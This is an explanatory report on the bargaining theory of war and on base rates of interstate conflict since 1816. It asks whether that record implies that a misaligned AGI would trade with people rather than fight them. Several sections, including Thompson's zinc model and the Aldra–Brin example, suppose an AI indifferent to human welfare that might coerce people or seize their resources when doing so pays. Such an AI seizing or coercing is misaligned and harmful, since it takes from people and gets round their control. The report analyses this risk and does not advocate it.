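# How often powerful actors trade, coerce or fight, and whether the record applies to advanced AI

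## What would it mean for a situation to favor cooperation or conflict?

Much of the modern theory of war starts from the facts that wars are costly and that most quarrels between states end without one. Rivals who fight over a territory lose soldiers and money and destroy part of what they are fighting for, so both would usually do better to agree on terms beforehand. Christopher Blattman, a professor of public policy at the University of Chicago, makes a strong claim about how often war is avoided in the Modern War Institute's *The Five Reasons Wars Happen*: "For every war that ever was, a thousand others have been averted".

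Some writers apply this reasoning to AGI, an AI system that can do most of the work people do and pursue long-term goals, and in particular to AGI whose goals conflict with human ones. They argue that if powerful actors usually settle, powerful AI systems would probably settle with people too. Matthew Barnett argued this in April 2024, in a comment on Dung's *The argument for near-term human disempowerment through AI*, because war generally costs more than trade whatever the two sides want. *AGI & War* attributes to the economist Garett Jones a simpler argument that very powerful entities already live alongside very weak ones and seem to prefer trading with them to destroying them. *What would power-seeking misaligned AGI actually do* comes to a similar conclusion through evolutionary biology and game theory, by looking at how groups of mutually powerful agents tend to reach an equilibrium.

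"Settle" is a loose word, though, and so is "usually".

### Four ways a quarrel can end

Aldra and Brin are two imaginary neighboring countries. Brin holds a river valley that is worth 100 units of money to it. Aldra could dam the river and get 130 from the valley. Aldra has the larger army and would win a war over the valley four times in five. Each side would spend 30 on the war, whoever won.

Aldra could buy the valley for 115. This would be an exchange, a deal that leaves both sides better off than if they had left each other alone. Aldra could instead move its army to the border and offer 10. Brin would sign because refusing would bring an attack, which it expects to be even worse. This would be a coerced settlement. Aldra could also occupy the valley overnight without making an offer, at a cost of 5, expecting Brin to protest but not shoot. If Brin's soldiers do shoot back and the fighting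 spreads, the result is a war.

| Outcome | Aldra's gain or loss | Brin's gain or loss | The two together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exchange | +15 | +15 | +30 |
| Coerced settlement | +120 | −90 | +30 |
| Seizure without a war | +125 | −100 | +25 |
| War (average result) | +74 | −110 | −36 |

All the figures compare the outcome with a world in which Aldra leaves the valley alone. A historian listing wars would count only the last row. The other three rows would count as "no war", even though Brin loses most or all of what the valley was worth to it in two of them. Those two are examples of predation, which means taking something by force or threat and leaving the other side worse off than if the taker had left it alone.

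War is the only outcome that makes the two countries poorer taken together. This waste gives both governments a reason to look for an alternative, but it gives Aldra no reason to pay a fair price. With these numbers, buying at a fair price is the least profitable of Aldra's four options, less profitable even than war. The wastefulness of war is therefore a reason to expect a strong party to avoid fighting, but it doesn't show whether the weak party will keep what it has.

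In *The Diplomacy of Violence*, the economist Thomas Schelling separated the two middle outcomes by what each requires of the victim. Taking something by brute force requires only enough strength to overcome resistance. Coercing someone into handing it over works only if they understand what the other side wants and believe both that refusing will hurt and that complying will stop the hurt. Someone who expects to die either way has no reason to comply. Schelling concluded that brute force can accomplish only what needs no collaboration. For example, Aldra can seize a valley by force, but it has to pay or frighten Brin's engineers to get them to run the dam.

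Schelling also warned that a lack of bloodshed does not mean a lack of force. Denmark came through the Second World War almost unharmed by European standards, but the threat of violence made the Danes submit. Similarly, a kidnapper who returns the victim unhurt after collecting the ransom has still committed a violent crime.

States also seize territory without a war, and this is not rare. The Strategic Studies Institute's *Defining and Deterring Faits Accomplis* reports that when Russia took Crimea in 2014, Ukraine lost about 10,000 square miles, two million citizens and most of its navy, with a single Ukrainian casualty. It credits the political scientist Dan Altman with finding 65 limited land grabs of this kind since 1945. Before 1945, states seeking conquest often started a war and then tried to occupy large territories. They now more often seize a small region and then try to avoid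 war, according to the summary of Altman's book in the Dickey Center's *Dan Altman* (2026).

Under these distinctions, some of Blattman's thousand averted wars were cases of coercion. His list of crises that could have set off a continental war before 1914 but did not includes Austria's seizure of Bosnia in 1908. He also includes the subjugation of Belarus among Russia's recent contests with its neighbors, few of which led to fighting. Blattman is right to count both as peace when explaining why wars break out, but that classification would mislead a reader who wants to know how the weak fare against the strong.

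### What a situation rewards and what the actors did

Even if Aldra bought the valley for the full 115, the situation would not have favored cooperation, because by the numbers above Aldra had a far more profitable option. It might have bought the valley anyway because its generals overrated Brin's army or because its voters would not tolerate robbery.

Now suppose that Brin fortifies the valley, so that Aldra would win only one war in five. If Aldra invades, Brin does better to fight, at an average loss of 50, than to give up land worth 100. Aldra would lose 4 on average from such a war, so it would not carry out a threat to invade. Its best option is now the purchase, which gains it 15. In the rest of this report, a situation favors an outcome when each side does best for itself by acting in the way that leads there, given how the other side will respond. The favored outcome depends on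 the payoffs, so it can change even if the actors and their wishes stay the same, as it did when Brin fortified the valley.

Thompson (2025), in *Some Economics of Artificial Superintelligence*, models this with an AI that gives no weight to human welfare. The AI wants zinc, which people own, and can buy it or steal it. Its best outcome is to steal without being punished, since it gets the zinc without paying. Its second best is to buy, and its worst is to steal and be punished. People move after the AI and decide whether to punish theft, and they lose something whether they punish it or let it stand. The AI can foresee their choice, so it buys if they would lose less by punishing and steals if they would lose more. Its goals and its indifference to people are the same in both cases. Thompson assumes the order of these payoffs rather than measuring it, so the model shows only that power and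 bad intentions do not by themselves determine whether the AI trades or steals.

Historians can see what Aldra did, but they mostly cannot see the table of payoffs, and there are well-known reasons why a state's actions may not match its payoffs. In *Rationalist Explanations for War*, the starting point for the modern bargaining theory of war, Fearon (1995) sets two of these reasons aside before turning to wars between rational states. Leaders may neglect or misjudge the losses a war would bring, or they may judge them correctly and fight anyway, because they enjoy the benefits while soldiers and citizens suffer the losses. Blattman finds some of each in Russia's invasion of Ukraine, where the ruler's advisers would not bring him bad news and he had little need to consider what ordinary Russians would suffer.

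*Political Bias and War*, by the economists Jackson and Morelli, turns the second reason into a ratio called political bias. It is the leader's share of what the country would gain from a war, divided by the leader's share of what the country has at risk. To illustrate the paper's model with invented figures, suppose two countries each have a wealth of 100 and an even chance of winning. A war costs each of them 10, and the winner takes 30 from the loser. The possible gain and the possible loss cancel out, so each country can expect to end up 10 poorer. But suppose one leader owns 5 percent of the national wealth and would take 10 percent of any spoils, a bias of 2. This leader has an even chance of gaining 3, which is worth 1.5. The leader also bears 0.5 of the war's cost and has an even chance of losing another 1.5, an expected loss of 0.75. Overall, the leader can expect to gain 0.25 from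 the war.

Bias can also fall below one. A leader who would lose office after a defeat may keep the peace even when a war would have benefited the country. So a war or a long peace in the historical record is only weak evidence that it benefited the country.

The replies to Barnett discussed how much this matters for AI. Wei Dai, another commenter on Dung's paper, suggested that people's empathy for one another must contribute to today's relative peace. If that is right, actors without empathy would fight more than people do when facing the same payoffs. Barnett answered that people presumably had empathy in 1500 too, when war was more common. This is evidence against empathy as an explanation for the decline in war, but it doesn't address Wei Dai's claim, restated in reply, that without empathy there would have been more wars both then and now. We can't settle this from the frequency of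 war alone, because it depends on both payoffs and scruples.

### Counting the cases

A base rate is how often an outcome occurs in a defined set of comparable cases, called the reference class. "Powerful actors usually settle" is a claim about a base rate, and that rate is undefined until someone specifies the reference class.

A hypothetical world of 20 states, observed for 50 years, has 190 pairs of states. Researchers usually work with the dyad-year, one pair observed for one year, and this world has 9,500 of them. Over the 50 years, 100 pairs have one militarized dispute each, meaning a threat, display or use of force by one state against the other, and 90 pairs have none. Ten of the disputes become wars, 28 end in coerced settlements, 12 end in seizures without a war, and 50 end in none of these ways. In 40 of the disputes, one side openly threatened to attack unless it got its way.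 Eight of these threats led to war, 28 made the target give in, and 4 were bluffs.

| What one counts | Number of cases | Share with a war | Share with war, seizure or coerced settlement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dyad-years | 9,500 | 0.1% | 0.5% |
| Pairs of states | 190 | 5% | 26% |
| Militarized disputes | 100 | 10% | 50% |
| Open threats to attack | 40 | 20% | 90% |

Every row describes the same 50 years. They could be called peaceful, because war broke out in about one dyad-year in a thousand, or brutal, because nine threats in ten ended in war or surrender.

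The two figures have different weaknesses. Most dyad-years are peaceful because the two countries had nothing to dispute. Two countries on opposite sides of an ocean, with no common interests, add 50 peaceful dyad-years over 50 years but no evidence that bargaining works. They add no examples of exchange either, since leaving each other alone is not a deal. The count of threats suffers from a selection effect. Governments tend to threaten when they expect the target to give in, so the threats they make are a poor guide to how a randomly chosen threat would turn out.

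Popular arguments that peace is the norm tend to use large denominators. Penguin Random House's description of Blattman's *Why We Fight* compares the fraction that turn violent with "millions of hostile rivalries" around the world. Barnett remarked that the vast majority of people are not in a war zone at any given time. This is true, but it is a rate per person, so it is weak evidence of how often a serious clash of interests ends in violence.

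Real data on conflict can also lose information when researchers simplify them. The standard list of militarized disputes comes from the Correlates of War project, and Steve Miller, who works on rival data, has described the problems with converting it to dyad-years, which give each pair of states one row per year. France and Italy began three separate disputes in 1860, but they have only one row for that year, so a column of ones and zeros records a single onset. More than 500 cases pose the same problem. The coding can also hide differences in severity. The project's threshold for war is about 1,000 battle deaths over a whole confrontation, so the Kargil fighting between India and Pakistan, with perhaps as few as 352 deaths in 1999, its worst year, can get the same code as the Iran–Iraq War.

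The choice of class matters even more than the choice of unit. Blattman's list of continental wars that never happened includes the two Balkan wars of 1912 and 1913. Those wars were fought, and they count as peace only if the class is limited to great-power wars. Jones looks at the strong and the weak today. Thompson's paper opens with Viking raids on the European coast, lords who extracted tribute from serfs, and governments that took from their subjects. Nobody would expect all these classes of powerful actors to have the same base rate.

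Philosophers call this the reference class problem. *Resolving the Reference Class Problem At Scale in Machine Learning* (Roth and Tolbert, 2025) distinguishes its traditional form, an obstacle to estimating the probability of a single case, from the form it takes when a system makes predictions about very many cases at once. A first encounter between people and a much more capable AI would be a single case. More data on states would reduce the error in each row of the table above but would not help us decide which row applies. That choice has to rest on similarity in the factors that determine the payoffs, such as how much fighting would hurt each side, whether the stronger party needs the weaker one's cooperation, and whether the weaker party can retaliate or leave. If an AI wants something that people already hold, dyad-years are a poor match because most of them involve no such clash.

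## If fighting wastes resources, why do powerful actors ever fight?

Fearon argued that because wars waste resources, an explanation of war must show why the two governments failed to find terms that gave each of them as much as it expected from the war, without the losses. Showing that a government had a lot to gain by fighting is not enough. Many common explanations leave out why the governments failed to find such terms. For instance, the absence of a world government means that nobody will stop two states from fighting, but it doesn't explain why they would fight instead of settling the dispute in a less wasteful way.

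### The bargaining range

Two sides, A and B, dispute a prize worth 1, such as a territory. If they fight, A wins the whole prize with probability p, and B wins it with probability 1 − p. The war also causes losses of a to A and b to B, each measured as a fraction of what the prize is worth to that side. A side that cares little about the prize therefore has a large loss by this measure, even if the war would do it little damage.

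On average, A expects to get p − a from a war, so it will accept any peaceful share of at least p − a. B expects to get 1 − p − b. If A takes a share x, B keeps 1 − x, which is at least as good for B as war if x is no more than p + b. So any share for A from p − a to p + b is at least as good as fighting for both sides. The width of this range, called the bargaining range, is a + b, the amount that the war would waste.

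Fearon gives the example of two people dividing $100 who can each pay $20 to fight for all of it, with an even chance of winning. Fighting is worth $30 to each, so both prefer any split between $31 and $69 to fighting. This result depends on three assumptions. Both sides know there is one true probability of victory, even if they estimate it differently. Neither side likes to gamble for high stakes. The prize can be divided, or one side can pay the other to make up the difference.

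Now suppose A is much stronger, with p = 0.9, a = 0.05 and b = 0.10. The range runs from 0.85 to 1, so B can keep at most 0.15 and might keep nothing. The costs alone don't determine where in the range the two settle. In Fearon's simplest version, A takes as much as it likes and B can only give in or fight. If A knows B's costs, it takes p + b, which here is the whole prize, and B gives in.

The model predicts peace in this case, but not good terms for the weaker side. B can keep at most 1 − p + a, which is B's chance of winning plus the harm a war would do to A. Harm to B doesn't raise this limit, and it lowers the minimum B would accept. If A had a 99% chance of winning and a war would hurt A by 0.01, B could keep at most 0.02. Already holding part of the prize doesn't protect B either. If B starts with half, A has 0.50 without a war but can expect 0.85 from one, so B must accept a coerced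 settlement and give up at least 0.35 to prevent an attack.

### Secrets and bluffs

Even when a bargaining range exists, the two sides may not know where it is. Suppose A knows that it would win nine times in ten but doesn't know how much a war would hurt B. The harm to B is equally likely to be 0.10 or 0.02. B would give up everything to avoid a war if the harm is 0.10, but would fight rather than accept less than 0.08 if it is 0.02.

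If A demands 0.92, B will agree in either case. If A demands everything, it gets 1 half the time and a war worth 0.85 the other half, an average of 0.925. Demanding everything is slightly better for A, so A accepts an even chance of a war that it could certainly have avoided. A would demand 0.92 instead if its own cost of fighting were above 0.06. Fearon proved more generally that when A is unsure of B's cost, some risk of war always remains if A's own cost is small enough.

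A tougher B would like to tell A that it will fight. But a weaker B would say the same thing, since a successful bluff would save it 0.08, so A has no reason to believe either of them. B's toughness is private information, and in this model, statements that carry no penalty for bluffing don't change A's demand or the risk of war. A convincing signal has to be one that a bluffer would hesitate to send. Governments can mobilize troops, station them abroad or make promises that would embarrass them at home if they backed down. Some of these signals are convincing because they make war more likely.

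In July 1914, Russia's foreign minister warned the German ambassador that Russia would not tolerate military measures against Serbia. The warning was accurate, but it did little to change minds in Berlin. Three days earlier, the German secretary of state had predicted "some blustering in St. Petersburg", and a Russia that was bluffing would probably have given the same warning.

Military secrets can cause the same problem. If A thinks it would win with probability 0.9 and B puts its own chance at 0.3, A wants at least 0.85 of the prize and B wants at least 0.20, which adds up to more than the whole. Rational governments could in principle pool what they know and agree on the odds, but Japan could not safely do this before it attacked Russia in 1904. Russian leaders thought they were almost certain to win and refused one compromise after another. Japan had much better intelligence, and its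 chief of staff estimated that it had about a 50% chance of winning if it attacked immediately. To convince the Russians, Japan would have had to explain how it planned to beat them, which would have made the plan less likely to work.

Private information can also explain why a weak side might fight a war it expects to lose. Resisting can earn it a reputation for being hard to subjugate. Fearon mentions Finland's resistance to the Soviet Union as a possible case.

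There is better evidence that wars result from secrets about willingness to fight than from secrets about military strength. If governments often went to war because of hidden military strength, their records should show leaders lowering their estimated chance of victory when an opponent stood firm. Fearon knew of no clear instance of this, although leaders very often revised their views of an opponent's willingness to fight.

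In *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006), Robert Powell pointed out two other weaknesses. Fighting reveals information, so wars over private information should end once each side has learned enough about the other. Yet of 123 civil wars that began between 1945 and 1999, 70 lasted at least five years. Other wars begin as uncertainty is shrinking. Britain made concessions to Hitler while it was unsure how much he wanted, and became less willing to do so as it grew more certain. In the standard models of private information, a fully informed Britain would have preferred to give Hitler whatever it took to satisfy him.

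### Promises that will not hold

A commitment problem can cause a war even when neither side has any secrets. Suppose A and B have to divide a prize of 1 in each of two periods, and each values the later prize as much as the earlier one. If they fight now, the winner takes both prizes. A would win with probability 0.9, and the war would use up resources worth 0.05 to A, so fighting now is worth 2 × 0.9 − 0.05 = 1.75 to A.

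B is growing stronger, and by the second period A's chance of winning will have fallen to p₂. To keep the peace now, B can offer A at most the whole of the first prize. In the second period, B would have no reason to give A more than the p₂ − 0.05 that A could expect from fighting over the remaining prize. Peace is therefore worth at most 1 + p₂ − 0.05 to A. If p₂ is below 0.80, this is less than the 1.75 A expects from attacking now, so A attacks, even if it would still probably win later.

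Suppose p₂ will be 0.5, and a war now would cost B 0.10, leaving B with a payoff of 0.10. If B could bind itself to give A 0.80 of the second prize, A would get 1.80 in total and B would get 0.20, so both would do better than by fighting. But when the second period came, B could offer 0.45 and A would have to accept it. A can foresee this, so it has no reason to rely on a promise of 0.80, even if B makes it sincerely today.

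Fearon stresses that the declining side, A in this example, fears the terms of a future peace, not a later attack by B. In 1914 some German leaders worried about the growth of Russian power, which would have let Russia push harder in the Balkans without a war. Russia might have wanted to promise restraint in exchange for peace, but nobody could have enforced such a promise over the following decades. This made German leaders more willing to risk war, though Fearon doesn't claim that it caused the First World War on its own.

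Powell worked out how large a shift in power has to be to cause war. In a version of the model with many periods, where both sides care almost as much about the future as about the present, war follows if the gain from fighting before the shift exceeds what the war would destroy. If war would destroy a fifth of the prize, a shift of more than 25 percentage points in the chance of winning is enough, and if it would destroy only a twentieth, just over five points is enough. A shift in power is therefore more likely to lead to war when war would destroy less. A rising side can sometimes prevent an attack by giving up part of its new strength, and Fearon suggests this is why European states that gained territory sometimes let their rivals take some as well.

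An advantage to striking first creates a similar problem. Suppose A and B are evenly matched, the prize is worth 1, and a war would use up resources worth 0.10 to each side. If it makes no difference who attacks first, each side will accept 0.40 or more, so many deals are possible. If the attacker wins 65 percent of the time, striking first is worth 0.55 to either side, and no division of the prize gives both that much. They could agree to split it in half, but each would then have reason to attack before the other did. Powell treats this as another shift in power, because a side that keeps negotiating gives its opponent the chance to strike. Fearon doubts that the advantage is often large enough to rule out every deal, since the European powers had lived in peace with the same weapons before July 1914.

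Powerful actors can end up fighting when the thing in dispute would give one side more power over the other. In 1939 the Soviet Union wanted some tiny islands in the Gulf of Finland, which Stalin seems to have thought he needed to defend Leningrad. The Finns refused, largely because they expected him to use the islands to press for more, and the Winter War followed.

Powell describes a later model by Fearon in which a weak state may keep making concessions rather than fight early, even though each concession weakens it further. One side demands a piece of land, becomes a little stronger by getting it, and then demands another. If each piece shifts the balance of power only slightly, the weakening side never fights, because each demand leaves it no worse off than a war would. War breaks out only when a single concession, such as a mountain pass, would shift the balance abruptly, and Powell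 shows that the shift has to be fairly large if fighting still wastes resources. Two unequal neighbors can therefore stay at peace for a long time while the weaker one loses its land piece by piece.

### Prizes that cannot be split

Some prizes seem impossible to share. Only one prince can sit on a throne, and a dispute over who should take the Spanish throne set off the Franco-Prussian War. If a prize must go entirely to one side, there may be no division that both sides prefer to fighting.

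Fearon accepted the logic of this explanation but doubted that it accounted for many wars. When two governments can't divide something, one can usually pay the other for it. The United States bought Louisiana from France and Alaska from Russia, and in 1898 President McKinley looked into buying Cuba to avoid a war over it. Rivals can also take turns or draw lots, as Mafia bosses apparently did to distribute construction contracts among their families. Two candidates for the Spanish throne could in theory have ruled in alternate years. Custom and domestic politics made that unthinkable, and Fearon considered these the real obstacles in such cases, rather than the nature of a throne.

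Powell argued that indivisibility is not a separate cause of war. A war over an indivisible prize is a lottery that destroys part of what the two sides might win. In the unequal example, A has a 90% chance of winning the war, which is worth 0.85 to A and nothing to B. If they drew lots with the same odds, the draw would be worth 0.90 to A and 0.10 to B. Both would prefer the draw, so a peaceful agreement exists even though nobody can divide the prize.

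If B loses the draw, it has nothing to gain by fighting, but if A loses, it would rather start a war worth 0.85 than accept nothing. B knows this, so it can't count on getting the prize even if it wins the draw. Powell compares this with arbitration, which saves both parties the cost of going to court only if the loser has to abide by the result. An indivisible prize is therefore another case of the commitment problem, in which the stronger side can't make a believable promise.

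### Leaders who gain from war, or misjudge it

In an article for the Modern War Institute, Blattman lists five reasons for war: leaders or societies may be unaccountable, ideological, biased, uncertain or unreliable. Uncertainty corresponds to private information and unreliability to commitment problems. In an interview with E-International Relations, he notes that people often call these two the rationalist causes of war. The other three affect the bargaining range by changing what leaders want or believe.

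Ideology can make fighting seem worthwhile for its own sake. Suppose the weaker side in the unequal example values resisting an invader at 0.30, on top of anything it might win. Even after subtracting its cost of 0.10, it would let A have no more than 0.70, but A wants at least 0.85, so no bargaining range remains. Blattman thinks something like this happened in Ukraine, where people refused to accept limits on their sovereignty despite what at first looked like military weakness. Biased estimates can also eliminate the range, but only if the two sides' estimates of their own chances of winning add up to more than 1 by at least a + b. A costlier war therefore leaves more room for error.

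Unaccountable leaders may fight to keep power as well as to take a large share of the spoils. Powell models a governing faction that is more likely to stay in office after a victory. Suppose its country would win a war with probability 0.7, and the war would destroy a tenth of the prize. The country as a whole can expect 0.63 of the prize from war, so a peaceful share of 0.65 should satisfy it. But whichever faction governs gets nine tenths of the country's share, and the opposition gets the rest. The current rulers have a 50 percent chance of staying in power if there is peace and a 90 percent chance if they win a war. War is therefore worth about 0.52 to them, while peace is worth at most 0.50, even if the other country hands over the entire prize.

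The opposition could avoid this war by promising to treat the present rulers generously if they lost office, but it has no way to guarantee that it would keep the promise. So a domestic commitment problem may partly explain a war that looks from abroad like the result of a leader's greed.

Blattman expects these causes to work together. In his account of the Ukraine war, unchecked power, uncertainty and the prospect of a stronger Ukraine left little room for a deal, so misjudgments that might otherwise have been harmless could lead to war. This is plausible, but it is hard to tell how much any one cause contributed, because the same leader may be isolated, ambitious and worried about decline at once.

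### Laboratory tests

Experimenters can make promises enforceable in a bargaining game, which historians can't do for a real crisis like that of 1914. Quek (2015), in *Rationalist Experiments on War*, used laboratory experiments to separate the effects of private information and commitment problems. Conflict became much more common when the players faced a commitment problem. When power was shifting between them, private information made no significant difference to how often they fought. Quek also found support for the effect of commitment problems in a case study of Japan's decision to go to war in the Pacific. The result for private information applies only when power is shifting, so private information could still affect conflict when the balance of power is stable.

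In *Preventive Wars*, Abbink, Dong and Huang (2022) ran an experiment that closely resembles the two-period example above. They recruited 230 students in Nanjing for three versions of a game, which each student played for 20 rounds with randomly chosen partners. In each of two stages, a rising player offered a declining player a share of 10 tokens. The declining player could accept or fight. A fight cost each player 5 tokens, and the winner took all 20 tokens from both stages.

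In the main version, the declining player had an 80 percent chance of winning a fight in the first stage but only a 30 percent chance in the second. An early war was therefore worth 0.8 × 20 − 5 = 11 tokens, more than the 10 that the rising player could hand over in the first stage. In a second version, the declining player's early chance of winning was 70 percent, so an early war was worth 9 tokens. The third version kept the early chance at 80 percent but had the computer enforce the rising player's offer for the second stage.

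| Version of the game | Value of an early war to the declining player | Most the rising player could credibly offer | Prediction | Early wars |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large shift in power | 11 | 10 | War | 56.6% |
| Smaller shift | 9 | 10 | Peace | 41.0% |
| Large shift, binding offers | 11 | 20 | Peace | 44.3% |

The differences go in the direction the theory predicts and are unlikely to be due to chance, but they are much smaller than predicted. The theory implies war in every round of the first version and in no round of the others. Players kept the early peace in more than two fifths of the rounds where the theory implies war, and they fought in about two fifths of the rounds where it implies peace.

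Some of these unexpected wars began with low offers. In the version with the smaller shift, the rising player offered the necessary 9 or 10 tokens only about half the time. With binding offers, the total was too low in 42.2 percent of cases. But even when the rising player made a binding offer of 11 tokens or more, the declining player fought 31.8 percent of the time. A model of players who care only about their average earnings can't explain this.

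In further versions of the experiment, Abbink and colleagues found fewer early wars when players could message each other beforehand or kept the same partner throughout. Raising the cost of fighting to 9 tokens also helped, as the model implies, and early wars almost disappeared when the rising player also offered as much as possible in the first stage.

Changes in the economic outlook may matter as well as shifts in relative power. In *War and Peace*, Jiang, Villeval and colleagues (2025) had players choose between keeping the status quo and challenging a rival while the outlook improved, stayed the same or got worse. Conflict was most common when the outlook was worsening and least common when it was improving. A model with psychological costs and a tendency to repay good or bad treatment in kind could explain this pattern. All of these experiments used small stakes, and none of the players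 answered to an army or an electorate. The experiments are therefore better evidence that a commitment problem can cause conflict than of how often it does so between states.

### What the model leaves out

The basic model assumes that peace costs nothing, but rivals often have to pay for armies to deter each other from attacking. Suppose A and B divide a prize of 1 every year for ten years, and each has to spend 0.05 a year on deterrence. An armed peace then leaves them 9 to share. If the winner of a war could disband its army afterwards, a war in the first year, with the same odds and costs as in the unequal example, would be worth 8.95 to A and 0.90 to B, a total of 9.85. No division of the 9 could therefore give both sides as much as they expect from war.

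Powell finds this reasoning in a 1953 letter from President Eisenhower to his secretary of state. Eisenhower seems to have believed that the United States could deter the Soviet Union, but he worried that the expense of doing so indefinitely might lead to dictatorship or war, and that the government might then have to consider starting the war itself at the best available moment. The United States didn't start that war, but the letter shows that an expensive peace can lead a government to consider even a very destructive war.

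The model also has only two parties, with no allies who might come to B's aid and no third power that might benefit if both exhausted themselves. We can't use it to predict how often wars will happen, either. Fearon acknowledged that states always have secrets and always lack a higher authority to enforce their agreements, so these conditions can't explain by themselves why one dispute leads to war and another doesn't. To explain that, we need to know how fast power is shifting in each case and how many resources a war would waste. We would need the same details for disputes involving AI systems, whose secrets, promises and losses from fighting might differ from those of states.

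Finally, the size of the prize is fixed. A and B fight over land or money that already exists, and B produces nothing that A might want to buy later. In the unequal example, A can take everything and lose nothing if B is ruined. If much of the prize depended on the work of B's people, as the dam depended on Brin's engineers, A would have a reason to hold back that p, a and b don't account for.

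## How often do rival states go to war?

Historians have counted the wars since 1816 fairly well, but the occasions on which a war was possible are much harder to count. The estimated rate of war depends heavily on how many of those occasions there were, as it did in the imaginary world of 20 states.

### All pairs of states

*Dyadic Models of Conflict*, a textbook chapter on peace research, counts 918,315 dyad-years between 1816 and 2014, where a dyad-year is one pair of states in one year. *Summary Statistics of the Militarized Interstate Confrontation Truly Dyadic, Dyad-Year (MIC-TDD) Data* (Gibler and Miller 2023) lists 8,412 entries for military confrontations in the same period, from threats to full-scale war. Each pair is entered twice for every year of a confrontation, once from each side, so the entries cover 4,206 dyad-years. On average, a pair of states had a confrontation under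 way in about one year out of 218, or 0.46 percent of the time.

The true figure is a little lower, because some pairs had several confrontations in the same year. Syria and Israel, for example, have 75 confrontation-years in only 47 calendar years.

Most entries fall far short of war. Gibler and Miller's lower estimate of deaths is zero for 68 percent of them and at least 1,000 for 7 percent. Entries with at least 1,000 deaths make up about one in 3,000 of all the entries that could have existed.

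A typical state still faces a real risk of war at some point, even though almost every dyad-year is peaceful, because it has many possible opponents and many years in which to fight them. In *Patterns in International Warfare, 1816-1965*, Small and Singer counted 50 wars between states, each with more than 1,000 battle deaths, and another 43 colonial and imperial wars. Of the 144 states on their list, 67, or nearly half, fought in at least one of these 93 wars. Small and Singer took the other 77 as a sign that war was less common than some people had thought.

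The rate also varies widely between pairs. Ten pairs account for 14 percent of Gibler and Miller's confrontation-years. North and South Korea were in confrontation in 58 of the 66 years from 1949 to 2014, and India and Pakistan in 51 of their first 68 years as neighbors. The average of 0.46 percent is far too high for most other pairs.

### Pairs within reach of each other

Many pairs of states would struggle to fight each other, so researchers often count only "politically relevant" pairs, which Lemke and Reed (2001), in *The Relevance of Politically Relevant Dyads*, describe as neighbors plus any pair that includes a major power. Bremer (1992), in *Dangerous Dyads*, compared seven conditions that might make war more likely, using all pairs of states from 1816 to 1965, and found that being neighbors mattered most.

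Limiting the count to relevant pairs can change the rate a great deal. As an invented example, suppose that one dyad-year in ten is relevant and that nine tenths of confrontations happen in those years. The average of 0.46 percent would then combine a rate of 4.1 percent among relevant pairs with one of 0.05 percent among the rest. But the limit leaves out some real conflicts, especially when distant states join a war that others started. Lemke and Reed also point out that relevant pairs are not a random sample of all pairs.

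*The Long Peace* (Siverson and Ward, 2002) found that pairs of major powers spent 78 months at war in 1,476 dyad-years from 1816 to 1913, or 0.44 percent of the time. From 1947 to 1989 they spent 99 months at war in 628 dyad-years, or 1.3 percent. The higher rate is surprising because historians call the second period the Long Peace.

All 99 months come from the Korean War, in which China fought the United States, Britain and France. The standard list of major powers includes China from 1950. If it included China from four years later, the rate for 1947 to 1989 would be zero instead of three times the nineteenth-century rate. The comparison also leaves out 1914 to 1946, which includes both world wars.

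### From dispute to war

Before 1939, 14 percent of disputes with a major power on each side escalated to war, according to a calculation by J. David Singer that Siverson and Ward report. Since 1946 the share has been close to zero, and Korea is the only exception.

For states in general, the share depends on how serious a quarrel has to be before it counts as a dispute. *Wars are becoming less frequent* (Gleditsch and Pickering, 2014) found recorded deaths in only 313, or about 20 percent, of 1,553 militarized disputes in which a state used force short of war. In May 1997, for example, Canada seized four American fishing boats after talks about salmon quotas broke down. The captains paid a fine and got their boats back. The standard data list this as a use of force by one state against another.

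The Interstate Crisis Behavior project has a narrower list, limited to events that made military hostilities more likely. It includes only two fishing disputes, both between Iceland and Britain, while clashes between coastguards and fishing boats make up about 7 percent of militarized disputes from 1945 to 2001. Leaving out minor incidents shortens the list but removes hardly any wars, so a crisis on it should be more likely to end in war than an average militarized dispute.

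Large wars cause a different problem, because researchers have to decide which states fought each other. Maoz, Johnson and colleagues (2019), in *The Dyadic Militarized Interstate Disputes (MIDs) Dataset Version 3.0*, report that about 85 percent of disputes have one state on each side, but that one of the rest can produce as many as 144 pairs of opposing states. The list of participants in the 1991 Gulf War puts Jordan on Iraq's side. The United States threatened Jordan, which took no military action, but a program that pairs every state on one side with every state on the other would record Jordan as starting a dispute with the United States. Maoz and colleagues checked such pairs by hand and deleted those in which neither state had acted against the other.

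| What one measures | Period | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Dyad-years with a confrontation, all pairs | 1816–2014 | 0.46% |
| Entries with at least 1,000 deaths, out of all possible entries | 1816–2014 | 0.03% |
| Time that pairs of major powers spent at war | 1816–1913 | 0.44% |
| Time that pairs of major powers spent at war | 1947–1989 | 1.3% |
| Disputes between major powers that became wars | 1816–1939 | 14% |
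| States that fought at least one international war | 1816–1965 | 47% |

### How a small yearly risk adds up

In recent centuries, great powers have fought about two very large wars with each other every hundred years, a risk of roughly 2 percent a year. If that risk is constant and each year is independent of the last, the chance of avoiding such a war is 82 percent over ten years and 49 percent over 35. Over the 77 years from 1945 to 2022, it is about 21 percent, so the world could have avoided such a war in that period by luck alone, though this would have been unlikely.

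The answer depends heavily on the definition of a great-power war. Siverson and Ward list ten wars between 1816 and 2000 with a major power on each side, or one every 18 or 19 years. Their list includes some fairly small wars, such as the one between Japan and the Soviet Union in 1938. The political scientist Jack Levy, whom they quote, estimated from five centuries of history that a 44-year peace among the great powers had a probability of 0.005, which implies a risk of war of about 11 percent a year.

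| Basis for the yearly risk | Risk per year | Chance of 44 years without war | Chance of 77 years without war |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two very large wars a century | 2% | 41% | 21% |
| Siverson and Ward's ten wars | 5.4% | 9% | 1.4% |
| Levy's estimate | 11% | 0.5% | 0.01% |

Using the ten-war list also means counting Korea, so the peace began in 1953 and had lasted 69 years by 2022. On this definition, the chance of a peace that long happening by luck is still only about 2 percent, so something probably did change.

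Siverson and Ward think the Long Peace was unremarkable. They looked at each pair of major powers separately for unbroken stretches of 42 years without war. They found enough of them, relative to the total years of peace, to put the probability of such a stretch at about a third. But Levy's estimate was for all the great powers at once. One pair can stay at peace for 42 years while other pairs are fighting, so both estimates can be right.

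We can also work out how much a long peace should change someone's mind. Suppose someone in 1945 thinks the risk of a great-power war is equally likely to stay at 2 percent a year or fall to half a percent. At the lower risk, the chance of 77 peaceful years is 68 percent, about 3.2 times the chance at the higher risk. By 2022, this person should be about 76 percent confident that the risk has fallen. They should still see a 43 percent chance of a great-power war in the next 77 years, because even half a percent a year adds up to 32 percent over that time.

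### Has war become rarer?

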